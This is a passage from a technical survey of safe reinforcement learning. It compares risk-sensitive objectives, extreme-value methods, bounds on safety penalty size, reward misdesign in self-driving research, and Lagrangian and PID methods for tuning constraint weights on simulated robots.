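Researchers still use this protocol, though the numbers vary. Moghimi and Ku kept the original settings. *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) halved the probability for HalfCheetah. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used stricter limits and a probability of 0.05 for all three robots.

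| Paper | HalfCheetah | Walker2D | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moghimi and Ku | Above 4: 70 at 10% | Above 0.5: 30 at 10% | Above 0.1: 50 at 10% |
| Fukazawa and colleagues | Above 5 or 10: 70 at 5% | Above 0.5: 30 at 10% | Above 0.1: 50 at 10% |
| Somavaji NS and colleagues | Above 2.5: 50 at 5% | Above 0.2: 30 at 5% | Above 0.03: 50 at 5% |

These changes also alter the average penalty, which for a speeding HalfCheetah is 7 per step in the original, 3.5 in RAMAC and 2.5 in the extreme-value paper. Scores from different papers therefore aren't comparable, even when the robot and benchmark name are the same.

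The newer results don't show that a cautious objective reliably helps offline. On medium logs, Moghimi and Ku compared an ordinary algorithm with a version that maximised their mix of mean and CVaR. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert. The mix raised the average score over the worst 20% of episodes from 70 to 82 on Walker2D, but lowered it from 43 to 39 on HalfCheetah and from 57 to 43 on Hopper. They attribute the drops to noisy estimates of the lowest quantiles, which are based on the fewest samples.

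Fukazawa and colleagues combined CVaR with a policy that can imitate several distinct styles of behaviour in a log. Their method had the best CVaR on all six logs in their main comparison. In a second comparison, they fixed in advance which stage of training to test and ran every robot for 1,000 steps. On four of the six logs, at least one method that maximised the mean then had a better CVaR than theirs, although several of the gaps were well within the noise. Picking the best stage of training afterwards requires test runs on the robot, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

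They also tested the two parts of their objective separately, on two logs with three training runs each. Adding the CVaR term to imitation raised the CVaR from 270 to 341 for HalfCheetah and from −96 to 128 for Walker2D, turning Walker2D's bad worst case into a decent one. With the CVaR term alone, both robots earned almost no reward, and 63% of the Walker2D agent's actions were unlike anything recorded in similar states.

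### Estimating what has hardly ever happened

Somavaji NS and colleagues concentrate on the problem of too few samples. Suppose that an agent faces a 0.5% risk of a penalty at each of 50 steps. About 78% of its episodes will contain no penalty at all, and it has to judge the bad cases from the remainder. If a critic estimates the value at quantile τ from N samples, the variance of its estimate is approximately

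τ(1 − τ) / (N · f²)

where f is the probability density of returns at that value. Where returns are ten times sparser, the critic needs 100 times as many samples to be equally precise. Rare penalties put the worst returns in just such a sparse region.

Their remedy comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that insurers and hydrologists use for floods larger than any on record. One of its central theorems is that, for many distributions, the amounts by which a random quantity exceeds a cut-off come to follow a generalised Pareto distribution as the cut-off rises. This family of curves has only two parameters, one for scale and one for how heavy the tail is, so a modest number of samples can be enough to fit it.

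The EVAC method learns the best 96% of returns in the usual way and fits a Pareto curve to the worst 4%. To train the critic, it samples returns from the ordinary part 96% of the time and from the fitted curve otherwise. The policy then maximises the average of the worst 5% of returns.

The agents in these tests could experiment themselves. With a penalty probability of 0.05, EVAC spent 2.9% of steps over the limit on HalfCheetah, 3.7% on Hopper and 3.0% on Walker2D. The best of three other methods spent 17%, 11% and 15%. The improvements in CVaR were much smaller, all less than one standard deviation between training runs. But EVAC's violations on Walker2D were about twice as deep as those of the other methods, averaging 0.41 radians past the limit. Like a 0-or-1 cost, the penalty does not depend on how deep a violation is.

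They also varied the penalty's probability on HalfCheetah. EVAC was over the speed limit on 1.1% of steps at a probability of 0.1, 2.9% at 0.05 and 6.4% at 0.03. The penalty stayed at 50 throughout, so its average fell from 5 to 1.5 per violating step. Violations may have risen because of this lower average, so the results don't show whether rarer penalties are harder to learn. Testing that would require raising the penalty as its probability fell.

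In theory, EVAC is weaker when penalties have a fixed size. The theorem requires a tail that thins out smoothly, but a sum of equal penalties moves in jumps up to a fixed maximum, so the Pareto curve is at best an approximation. EVAC also fits the curve to the critic's own estimates, so it can smooth and extend what the critic has learned about penalties but can't add information about ones that never occurred.

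In a further test, every violating step incurred a penalty of random size. For HalfCheetah, the penalty was twice the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the 0.5 in the formula is the standard deviation, the penalty averages 0.8 and exceeds 3 about once in 370 violating steps. EVAC again had the fewest violations, at 0.9% of steps. But its CVaR, the objective it was supposed to maximise, was the lowest of the four methods, at 116 against 210 for the best.

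### Two variables: "and" or "or"?

For the three robots, the penalty in each of these protocols depends on a single variable. The circle in Ma and colleagues' task depends on two position coordinates, but it still defines one event with one penalty. A penalty that covers two variables, such as speed and pitch, again requires a choice between "and" and "or", and that choice now also determines how rare the penalty is.

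Suppose each of two variables is out of range on 5% of steps, independently of the other, and p is 0.1. Both are out of range on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of steps, so an "and" rule produces one penalty in 4,000 steps. At least one is out of range on 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of steps, so an "or" rule produces one in about 103. With a third such variable, the "and" rule produces one penalty in 80,000 steps and the "or" rule one in about 70.

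Independence is a strong assumption for a robot whose variables move together. The rates change a good deal without it:

| How the two violations relate | Penalty if both are out | Penalty if either is out |
|---|---|---|
| Never at the same time | Never | 1 in 100 steps |
| Independent | 1 in 4,000 steps | 1 in 103 steps |
| Always at the same time | 1 in 200 steps | 1 in 200 steps |

The designer can predict the penalty rate under an "or" rule to within a factor of two from the separate violation rates. Those rates are almost no help in predicting the penalty rate under an "and" rule, so the designer has to measure how often the violations occur together.

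The choice also affects how much CVaR can help. In a 200-step episode with independent violations, the two-variable "and" rule gives 0.05 penalties on average. If nothing else varies much, nearly all of them fall in the worst tenth of episodes, so they lower the 10% CVaR by about half of L. With three variables, the reduction is only 2.5% of L, so an agent that maximises CVaR would ignore the penalty almost as readily as one that maximises the mean.

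Rare penalties are an even bigger problem for an agent that learns from a log. In a log of 10,000 steps, the two-variable "or" rule would produce about 98 penalties. The "and" rule would produce two or three, with an 8% chance of producing none. Violations also tend to occur on consecutive steps, so those few penalties may all come from one or two incidents.

Penalties are even rarer in logs from careful operators. If each variable is out of range on only 1% of steps, the "and" rule gives one penalty in 100,000 steps, 25 times fewer than before. Armengol Urpí and colleagues motivate offline learning by the need to use data from safe policies, but much of the data in their robot logs lies in the unsafe region, so their results provide little evidence of how an agent would perform when trained on a log with few violations.

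When the designer already knows the limits, much of this scarcity is avoidable. The log records speed and pitch at every step, so a program can mark each violation with a cost of 1. With p = 0.1, this gives ten times as many examples as random penalties do, and the agent doesn't learn from violations that went unpenalized. Random penalties are useful for testing whether an agent can be cautious about a hazard it can't anticipate, but they are an inefficient way to teach a known limit. No formula can label real breakages in advance, so for those the agent has only the few examples in the log.

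## How large must a penalty be to keep an agent safe?

In the speeding car example, full throttle earns 70 more than the legal trip before fines and incurs 2.4 fines on average. The penalty must therefore rise from 25 to just over 70 / 2.4 ≈ 29.2 for the legal trip to be the better of the two.

That was easy because the fines start as soon as the car speeds. But an agent in an irrecoverable state may keep collecting ordinary rewards for some time before the violation, so discounting shrinks the penalty.

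### A penalty that works for any task

Thomas and colleagues derive a penalty that is large enough for any task whose rewards lie between r_min and r_max. In their version of the problem, an agent that enters the unsafe region stays there forever and receives −C at every step. An action is unsafe if it leads into that region or into an irrecoverable state, from which the agent will enter the region within H* steps.

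The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can at best earn r_max for H* steps and then −C forever. Of the 1/(1 − γ) that a constant reward of 1 is worth, the part after the first H* steps is γ^H*/(1 − γ). The best outcome is therefore

[r_max·(1 − γ^H*) − C·γ^H*] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations forever. At worst it earns r_min at every step, which adds up to r_min/(1 − γ). Every safe action beats every unsafe one if the first total is below the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) and solving for C gives

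C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

(The unsafe action itself takes a step before the H* steps begin, so the exponent should strictly be H* + 1. With γ = 0.99 this hardly matters.)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives these minimum penalties:

| Steps to disaster, H* | C per step | Total discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 65 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
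| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

The slower the variable that leads to disaster, the larger the penalty has to be. The braking car needed at most 50 steps to stop, so a modest penalty is enough. The drone that could no longer reach its charger had 800 seconds of flight left, so with one-second steps the required penalty C is about 3,100. With 0.1-second steps and the same γ, C has 35 digits. Raising γ to 0.999, so that the agent looks equally far ahead in seconds, reduces C to about 3,000.

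Most simulators end the episode at a violation, so the agent receives the penalty only once. That penalty therefore has to equal the total, C/(1 − γ). A single penalty of 0.11 would be about a hundred times too small.

### What the bound assumes

The proof requires deterministic dynamics, a known H* and an agent that finds the optimal policy. An agent that is still learning the dynamics can't compute the true values that the proof compares. Thomas and colleagues extend the result to an agent that uses a model to predict a set of possible next states, always including the real one, and plans for the worst of them. The guarantee then covers only states where some action has a high enough worst-case value.

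They also sketch a version for random dynamics, in which an action counts as safe if the agent can afterwards keep its risk of ever violating a limit below p. Any other action must lead to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. The formula works only if q·γ^H exceeds p, which requires a clear gap between low-risk and high-risk actions. With p = 1%, q = 90% and H = 10, C rises from 0.11 to about 0.23. If risks vary smoothly from one action to the next, q can't exceed p, and no penalty satisfies the formula.

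The usual learning algorithms can break the last assumption even when training succeeds. Soft actor-critic (SAC), for example, rewards the agent for keeping its actions random, and a parameter called the temperature scales this reward. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) shows that no finite penalty makes such an agent completely safe, because every action keeps some probability. If an unsafe action's value is 10 below a safe one's, then at a temperature of 1 the agent picks it e^(−10) times as often, or about once for every 22,000 safe choices. At a temperature of 5, it picks the unsafe action about a seventh as often as the safe one. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature. After training, the designer can have the agent always take its most probable action, which is safe once the penalty exceeds some finite size.

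### The bound in practice

Thomas and colleagues built the penalty into an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), which uses SAC. SMBPO trains several networks to predict the system's next state, simulates 10 steps ahead from states it has visited, and recalculates C from the rewards seen so far. The agent can therefore receive the penalty in simulation before it has a real accident. The proof doesn't cover the practical algorithm, because it averages over the networks' predictions instead of planning for the worst one. Planning for the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore.

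SMBPO was tested on four simulated robots, with five training runs each. Hopper, Ant and Humanoid violated the safety rule by falling over, and Cheetah by touching the ground with its head. SMBPO matched or beat the returns of four other safe-learning algorithms, with far fewer violations during training. Those four had no predictive model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone. A fairer comparison is with MBPO, which is the same algorithm with C = 0. MBPO learned about as quickly but had more violations.

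When they fixed C by hand instead, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. The bound doesn't account for this slowdown, since in theory a penalty can never be too large.

### How the task's reward changes the answer

The bound covers every task in a given reward range, so it can be far larger than one particular task needs. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study how the required penalty depends on the reward, and prove that some finite penalty is large enough if the dynamics are deterministic and failure follows within a bounded time. For any penalty above that size, the agent's best policy is the best safe policy.

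Their main example is a simulated satellite with two state variables, its distance from the planet and its speed toward or away from it. It fails by crashing or by leaving radio range. They tried three rewards:

| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target orbit, 0 elsewhere | Anything above 0 |
| 1 for being near the target distance, at any speed | 111 |
| Deductions for high speed and for thrust | 136 |

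The second reward pays a satellite that shoots past the target distance on its way to failure. The third makes some safe states so unpleasant that failing early scores better. (These penalties are large partly because γ was only 0.6, which makes the agent very short-sighted.)

Rewards like the last two are common because they give the agent something to learn from before it reaches the goal. With such rewards, a designer who adds a small deduction for energy use may also have to raise the safety penalty. Applying the penalty earlier can keep it smaller. According to Massiani and Heim's analysis, if one doomed state always leads to another, it is better to penalise the first, since this shortens the delay.

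### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for random dynamics from the start. In their setting, every episode ends in either a safe or an unsafe terminal state, without discounting, and a safe policy is one that makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. They define the *Minmax penalty* as

(R_min − R_max) × diameter / controllability

or R_min, if that is lower. The *diameter* is the longest expected time to reach any terminal state, over all starting states and all policies that eventually reach one. *Controllability* measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. For each pair of policies, one finds the state where their chances differ most, and controllability is the smallest such difference over all pairs. It is 1 if the dynamics are deterministic and approaches 0 as actions stop mattering.

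The smallest example of the Minmax penalty has a safe route of two steps and an unsafe route of one, with a reward of −1 per step. With no randomness, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the penalty is −2. This is correct because the agent prefers the unsafe route until the penalty for ending there is worse than the total reward for two ordinary steps. If each action instead has the opposite effect 40% of the time, the safe and unsafe routes end safely with probabilities of 60% and 40%, so controllability falls to 0.2 and the penalty becomes −10. When a safer choice lowers the risk only slightly, the penalty for each accident must be larger for that difference to affect the agent's choice.

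Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty harsher than the Minmax penalty produces a safe optimal policy. They also state that any milder penalty produces an unsafe policy, which would make the Minmax penalty the smallest that works. This second claim looks too strong, because in the same example a milder penalty based on controllability alone was also enough when the dynamics were close to uniformly random.

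Computing the two quantities exactly would require checking every policy, so the practical algorithm uses an estimate. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm penalizes it by the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far. On a small grid where the agent had to avoid lava, this penalty grew as the agent's movements became more random.

A harder test used a modified Safety Gym task in which any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. An ordinary algorithm and two constrained ones, including CPO with a budget of 0, learned to collect reward quickly but often crashed. With the estimated penalty, the ordinary algorithm crashed far less often but earned lower returns. The method covers only violations that end the episode and treats them all as equally bad.

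### Penalties that are too small

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked the rewards used in published research on self-driving cars. They could use nine of these rewards to compare a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favoured leaving it parked. Suppose that parking scores 0, a successful trip 1 and a crash −L. Driving then scores better whenever the chance of a crash is below 1/(1 + L), so a penalty of 10 accepts anything up to one crash in 11 trips. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the US. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine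 came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

These penalties may have been small on purpose. An agent crashes constantly early in training, and if the penalty for each crash is large, it may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true size as the driving improves.

### Penalties that are too large

A very large penalty also makes values harder to learn. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the penalty for a crash is 10,000, a 1% error in the estimated value of crashing is as large as that return. Much of the network's training goes toward fitting the penalty, and the network may fail to distinguish good driving from mediocre driving.

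*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) gives a measured example, although the penalty there was for failing the task. A group of agents had to collect data and then reach their final positions. The same learning algorithm trained them with three different rewards, 30 times each:

| Reward | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| Large penalty for failing | 105.8 |
| No penalty | 27.8 |
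| Penalty adjusted during training (a Lagrange multiplier) | 18.1 |

The large penalty was much worse than none at all, and its results also varied the most between runs.

A larger penalty can't correct a badly defined unsafe region either. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars whose size it couldn't observe. The collision penalty didn't depend on how narrowly the arm missed a pillar, and each step reduced the reward, so the arm learned to pass within 9.6 mm. When Hao made the pillars thicker after training, the arm hit them. Making the penalty 25 to 50 times larger produced a safety margin in only one or two training runs out of ten.

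Penalizing the arm for coming within 8 cm of a pillar worked much better. Its clearance rose to 47.9 mm, and it reached the goal without a collision more than 88% of the time at every pillar size tested. Without this penalty, the rate fell below 10% for the thickest pillars. However, the penalty also made the arm's path about 19% longer.

### When ending the episode pays

Many designers end the episode at the first violation so that the agent loses all later rewards. This punishes the agent only if those rewards are positive. The car on a line loses 10 per step until it arrives. If speeding ended the episode, full throttle would end it on step 11 with a return of −110. The legal trip earns 70, so the best policy is still to obey. But an agent that hasn't yet found the goal loses 4,000 over a full 400-step episode, so speeding looks better to it than continuing. Removing that incentive would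 take a penalty of almost 3,900.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) describes this trap in a simpler system. A controller with a single adjustable number had to balance a pendulum and was penalized at every step for leaning and for effort. The best setting was about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum back toward upright. When episodes ended at a lean of 2 radians, a second, false optimum appeared at 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum over, ending the episode and stopping the per-step penalties. A penalty for ending the episode, or a constant bonus for every step survived, largely removed the problem. Ending episodes early also helped by eliminating another false optimum, in which the pendulum hung down.

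The opposite mistake, giving only positive rewards, can make an agent stall. *Imitation learning* algorithms infer a reward from demonstrations, and some can produce only positive or only negative rewards. In the experiments in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with all-positive rewards ran every episode to the time limit and never learned the task. Agents with all-negative rewards did well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, theirs ended sooner, but they succeeded less often than agents whose rewards could be positive or negative.

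The bound of Thomas and colleagues accounts for this through its r_max term. If rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, the total penalty for H* = 10 rises from 10.6 to 110.6. The extra 100 is what an agent could save by avoiding a reward of −1 at every future step.

A survival bonus of b per step has the same effect as a one-time penalty of b/(1 − γ) for falling, at least when episodes have no time limit. The bonuses are worth b/(1 − γ) to a robot that never falls, and a robot that falls loses the bonuses it has yet to collect. For this reason, Thomas and colleagues removed the bonuses from their robots' rewards before testing their own penalty.

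*Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a two-legged walker. With γ = 0.99, these would correspond to penalties of 0, 100 and 500 for a fall. The walker clearly did best with a bonus of 1. Without a bonus, it struggled to learn a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of its task. Massiani and von Rohr's team saw something similar in Hopper, with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy postures. At high temperatures, training sometimes produced a robot that hopped forward and sometimes one that stood still.

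## Can weights be found for penalties on several variables?

A designer who constrains one state variable can look for a penalty that is large enough. Constraining several variables requires a separate weight for each cost in the reward R − Σ w_k·C_k. Raising one weight reduces the relative effect of the others, so the designer can't tune them one at a time.

### Searching by trial and error

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy and colleagues searched for penalty weights in a simulated arena. The agent had to reach a goal tile while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps with each combination.

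| Requirements | Agents trained | Agents that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many (all 7 met the requirement) |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The third search used about a billion steps of simulation and found nothing. A fourth weight would have raised the number of agents to 2,401.

The rows differ in more than the number of weights. Looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal, whereas the lava is often in the way, so the second search was harder for that reason too. Seven values per weight is also a coarse grid, and good weights may lie between the values tried. But a designer who had used a billion steps would not know whether to try a finer grid, train for longer or relax a requirement.

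A cheaper approach is to give every constraint the same weight and adjust only that. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tried this on the four robots of the Real-World RL suite, with the reward

(1 − α)·r_b + α·r_c

where r_b is the task's own reward, r_c is the number of constraints satisfied at that step, and α lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1 − α doesn't change which policy is best, so each satisfied constraint has a weight of α/(1 − α) relative to the task. That is 0.25 at α = 0.2, 1 at α = 0.5 and 9 at α = 0.9.

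With both learning algorithms tested, the agents quickly began to respect the constraints as α rose, but too high a value quickly ruined their performance on the task. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the mixture naive. Like a pooled cost, it counts a blow to the humanoid's head the same as a joint slightly outside its interval.

### Letting training set the weights

Lagrangian methods start from the budgets instead. The designer states a budget d_k for each cost, and training adjusts a weight λ_k, the Lagrange multiplier, until the policy meets it. Formally, the method looks for a solution to

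max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of [ J_R(π) − Σ λ_k·(J_Ck(π) − d_k) ]

The inner minimum enforces the budgets. If a policy exceeds budget k, J_Ck − d_k is positive, so increasing λ_k lowers the total without limit. If the policy meets every budget, the total is lowest when the multiplier is zero for each budget that is not fully used, which leaves just J_R. The outer maximum therefore selects the feasible policy with the highest return.

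In practice, the algorithm alternates between three steps:

1. Hold the multipliers fixed and improve the policy on the reward R − Σ λ_k·C_k, using any ordinary learning algorithm.
2. Measure the policy's average cost J_Ck for each constraint.
3. Update each multiplier by λ_k ← max(0, λ_k + η·(J_Ck − d_k)), where η is a small step size.

With a budget of 25 and η = 0.01, an average cost of 65 raises the multiplier by 0.4, and a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The multiplier can't go below zero, since a negative weight would reward violations.

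The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. At the solution, the multiplier equals the extra return that one more unit of budget would allow. For the delivery robot from earlier, whose fast route earned 20 more reward for 10 units of cost, the multiplier is 2.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the best multiplier, or penalty weight, varies. On eight simulated tasks, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, ten times each, and plotted return against cost. The best multiplier depended strongly on the task. The slope of the curve also changed within a task, so a multiplier that suits one cost limit can be wrong for another.

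Each multiplier's update depends only on its own cost and budget, so adding a fourth constraint now requires one more update rule in the same training run instead of seven times as many runs.

Lagrangian methods still need some tuning. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation for the software library OmniSafe, warns that users often have to set the multiplier's starting value and step size by hand, and that results are sensitive to both. The agent may earn little reward if either is too large, and may violate the constraints if they are too small.

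### Why costs swing above and below the budget

The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above its budget. It therefore peaks when the cost has fallen back to the budget and the agent no longer needs such a large penalty. The cost then keeps falling well below the budget while the multiplier slowly shrinks. By the time the cost rises back to the budget, the multiplier is too small to hold it there.

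A toy model shows the pattern. The budget is 25, the right multiplier is 1 and η = 0.01. The cost starts at 45 and the multiplier at 1. After each update, the cost changes by 20 × (1 − multiplier), so it falls when the multiplier is above 1 and rises when it is below 1.

| Update | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.19 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Cost | 45.0 | 24.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 | 41.4 |
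| Cost with a proportional term | 45.0 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 25.0 | 26.2 |

With the plain update, the cost keeps swinging between about 5 and 45. Its average is close to the budget, but half of the policies exceed the budget, and a designer who stops training at update 12 gets an unsafe policy.

The last row uses a remedy from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They noticed that the plain update is what engineers call integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. Most industrial controllers add a response to the present error and to its rate of change, and are called PID controllers, for proportional, integral and derivative. The new rule is

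λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

where Δ is the present excess over the budget, I is the running sum of past excesses (never below zero) and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The three K's are strengths that the designer chooses. In the toy model, K_P = 0.02 makes the multiplier shrink as soon as the cost drops, before the accumulated sum has caught up. The derivative term can raise the multiplier while the cost is still within its budget but climbing quickly.

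Stooke and colleagues tested this on Safety Gym. The plain update made costs oscillate or overshoot in most of its environments, and adding a proportional term damped the oscillations. In four environments, with robots ranging from a simple point to a four-legged walker, the proportional term also reduced total violations during training over a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and returns fell.

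If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same but the right multiplier becomes ten times larger, so a controller tuned for the old rewards responds too weakly. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. Learning was then nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

Later comparisons are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID method and a plain Lagrangian one, even after considerable tuning. Spoor and colleagues found that neither update was consistently better across their eight tasks and the ranking depended on the budget. *CSPO* (2026) notes that PID control reduces oscillation but adds settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates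 and compensates for disturbances. It reports less oscillation than with either PID control or the plain Lagrangian method, though so far only in simulation.

Another approach changes the optimization problem that determines the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the exact solution to the inner minimization sets the multiplier to zero when the average cost is below the budget and to its largest allowed value when the average cost is above it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces this jump with a smooth curve and computes the multiplier directly, without a step size. The penalty can also begin before the average cost reaches the budget. For example, it begins at half the budget if every episode has the same cost.

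The smooth curve has a strength parameter, β, which determines where training settles. Yu and colleagues prove that the method reaches the true constrained optimum when β equals the optimal multiplier divided by a weighted average of the cost. The designer doesn't know that multiplier in advance, so β has to be guessed. For other values of β, they prove bounds on how far the policy can exceed the budget and how much reward it can lose, so the choice of β matters less than the choice of a fixed weight.

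### When violations are rare

When the budget is small, the plain update can raise the multiplier much faster than it can lower it. Suppose the agent may be in lava on at most 0.1% of steps, and early in training it spends half its time there for 100 updates. Each of those updates raises the multiplier by 0.499·η, for a total of 49.9·η. Once the agent avoids lava completely, each update lowers the multiplier by only 0.001·η, so it takes 49,900 updates to undo the rise. The agent may be overcautious for the rest of training.

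With a budget of zero, the multiplier can never fall. This is one reason Lagrangian methods are poorly suited to the zero budgets argued for earlier.

Rare violations are also hard to measure. In a larger game world, Roy and colleagues set the lava budget at 0.1% and updated the multipliers from the latest 5,000 steps. An agent exactly at the budget would average five steps in lava per batch. If each visit lasted 20 steps, the agent would average one visit every four batches. Most batches would then show no time in lava, and most of the others would show 0.4%, four times the budget. The multiplier would therefore keep changing even though the policy met the budget on average.

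Larger batches reduce this noise but take longer to collect. Reusing older data doesn't solve the problem, because it comes from earlier policies. In preliminary experiments, Roy and colleagues found that frequent updates from large samples of partly outdated data made the multipliers overshoot significantly. They compromised between noise, outdated data and training time.

### Multipliers that grow without end

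While the agent can't satisfy a constraint, the constraint's multiplier keeps growing. Roy and colleagues demonstrated this by requiring that the agent never touch the ground, which was impossible. After 7.5 million steps they replaced this constraint with a feasible one, but by then the multiplier was so large that it destabilised learning, and the agent's performance collapsed.

Their remedy is to normalise the multipliers so that they share a fixed total of 1 with the weight on the main reward:

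λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a_0) + Σ exp(z_j))

Training adjusts the numbers z_k, while a_0 is a constant. The main reward's weight is the remainder, λ_0 = 1 − Σ λ_k. One constraint can still dominate, but no multiplier can exceed 1. In the same test, learning remained stable.

Normalising the weights shrinks the main reward's weight when many constraints are unsatisfied at once. With a_0 = 0 and five constraints at z = 3, the main reward's weight is about 1%, so the agent has almost no incentive to work on its task.

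Something similar happened when they imposed five constraints in the arena: the three from the grid search, a speed limit and a cap on time spent off the ground. The agent could solve the task under any one of these, but with all five it learned to satisfy the constraints and never learned to reach the goal. Once it had settled into this harmless behaviour, almost any attempt to reach the goal broke a constraint.

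Roy and colleagues then made success a constraint as well, requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. While the agent falls short of this rate, the multiplier on the success constraint grows until the agent breaks other constraints for a while to learn the task. With this addition, the agent satisfied all five constraints and reached its goal.

The success constraint alone gives the agent a signal only when it reaches the goal. The final version therefore weights the main reward by λ_0 or the success multiplier, whichever is larger. The agent receives the main reward for getting closer to the goal as well as for reaching it, so it learned the task much faster. The same method worked in the larger game world with four constraints, an 80% success requirement and 50 million training steps.

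The three-weight grid search found no policy that was both feasible and good at the task. The multipliers found weights that produced a feasible policy, but the agent still didn't do its task until extra pressure to succeed was added early in training. Some of the 343 failures in the grid search may therefore have been failures of exploration, in which the final weights were acceptable but the agent couldn't find a good policy. A changing multiplier can help because, unlike a fixed weight, it can favour the task first and the constraints later.

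The success constraint also encourages violations during training. That is acceptable for a video game character, but for a real robot it would mean deliberately allowing accidents so that the robot can learn from them.

### A problem that no weights can solve

Even perfect tuning sometimes isn't enough. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 the agent must move to R1 or R2, and from R1 or R2 it can stay or go back to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and at least a third in R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0.

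The solution is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability at every step, which divides the time equally among the three places. Suppose a designer tries to produce this behaviour with weights, giving a reward of 1 per step in R0, λ_1 in R1 and λ_2 in R2.

| Weights | Best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R0 every second step | Half the time in R0, too little in R1, R2 or both |
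| λ_1 above 1 and above λ_2 | Stay in R1 forever | No time in R2 |
| λ_2 above 1 and above λ_1 | Stay in R2 forever | No time in R1 |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything | Every policy earns 1 per step |

If the weights are equal and above 1, the best policy is to stay forever in either R1 or R2, which also fails. Only the last row includes the right policy, but it also includes every wrong one. Even with the perfect weights, an agent could stay in R1 forever and get the highest possible score.

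This is the same problem as the delivery robot's, but the required mixture is less odd. A motor that must rest a third of the time has the same structure.

Constrained reinforcement learning has *zero duality gap*, which means that with the best weights, the highest penalised score equals the return of the best feasible policy. This equality does not guarantee that the weights identify that policy. Every optimal constrained policy maximises the penalised reward, but other policies may too. If only one policy attains the maximum, the weights identify it. If the constrained problem requires a randomised policy, there must be a tie, because the penalised problem always has a deterministic best policy.

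A Lagrangian method therefore never converges on this problem. The multipliers hover around 1, and the agent switches from one extreme policy to another. Its behaviour satisfies the constraints on average over the whole of training, but stopping at any given moment would leave a policy that violates them. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' training run, the agent also had to relearn its behaviour at each switch. One multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 episodes, but the policy didn't change until about 8,000 episodes later.

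Algorithms such as SAC, which reward the agent for random actions, partly avoid the problem because this reward breaks ties in favour of the most random policy. In the three-place example with both weights at 1, that policy chooses each action half the time, which happens to meet the time requirements exactly. Slightly different weights would shift the mixture to suit other time requirements. However, the agent also acts randomly near an unsafe region.

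### Keeping the multipliers running

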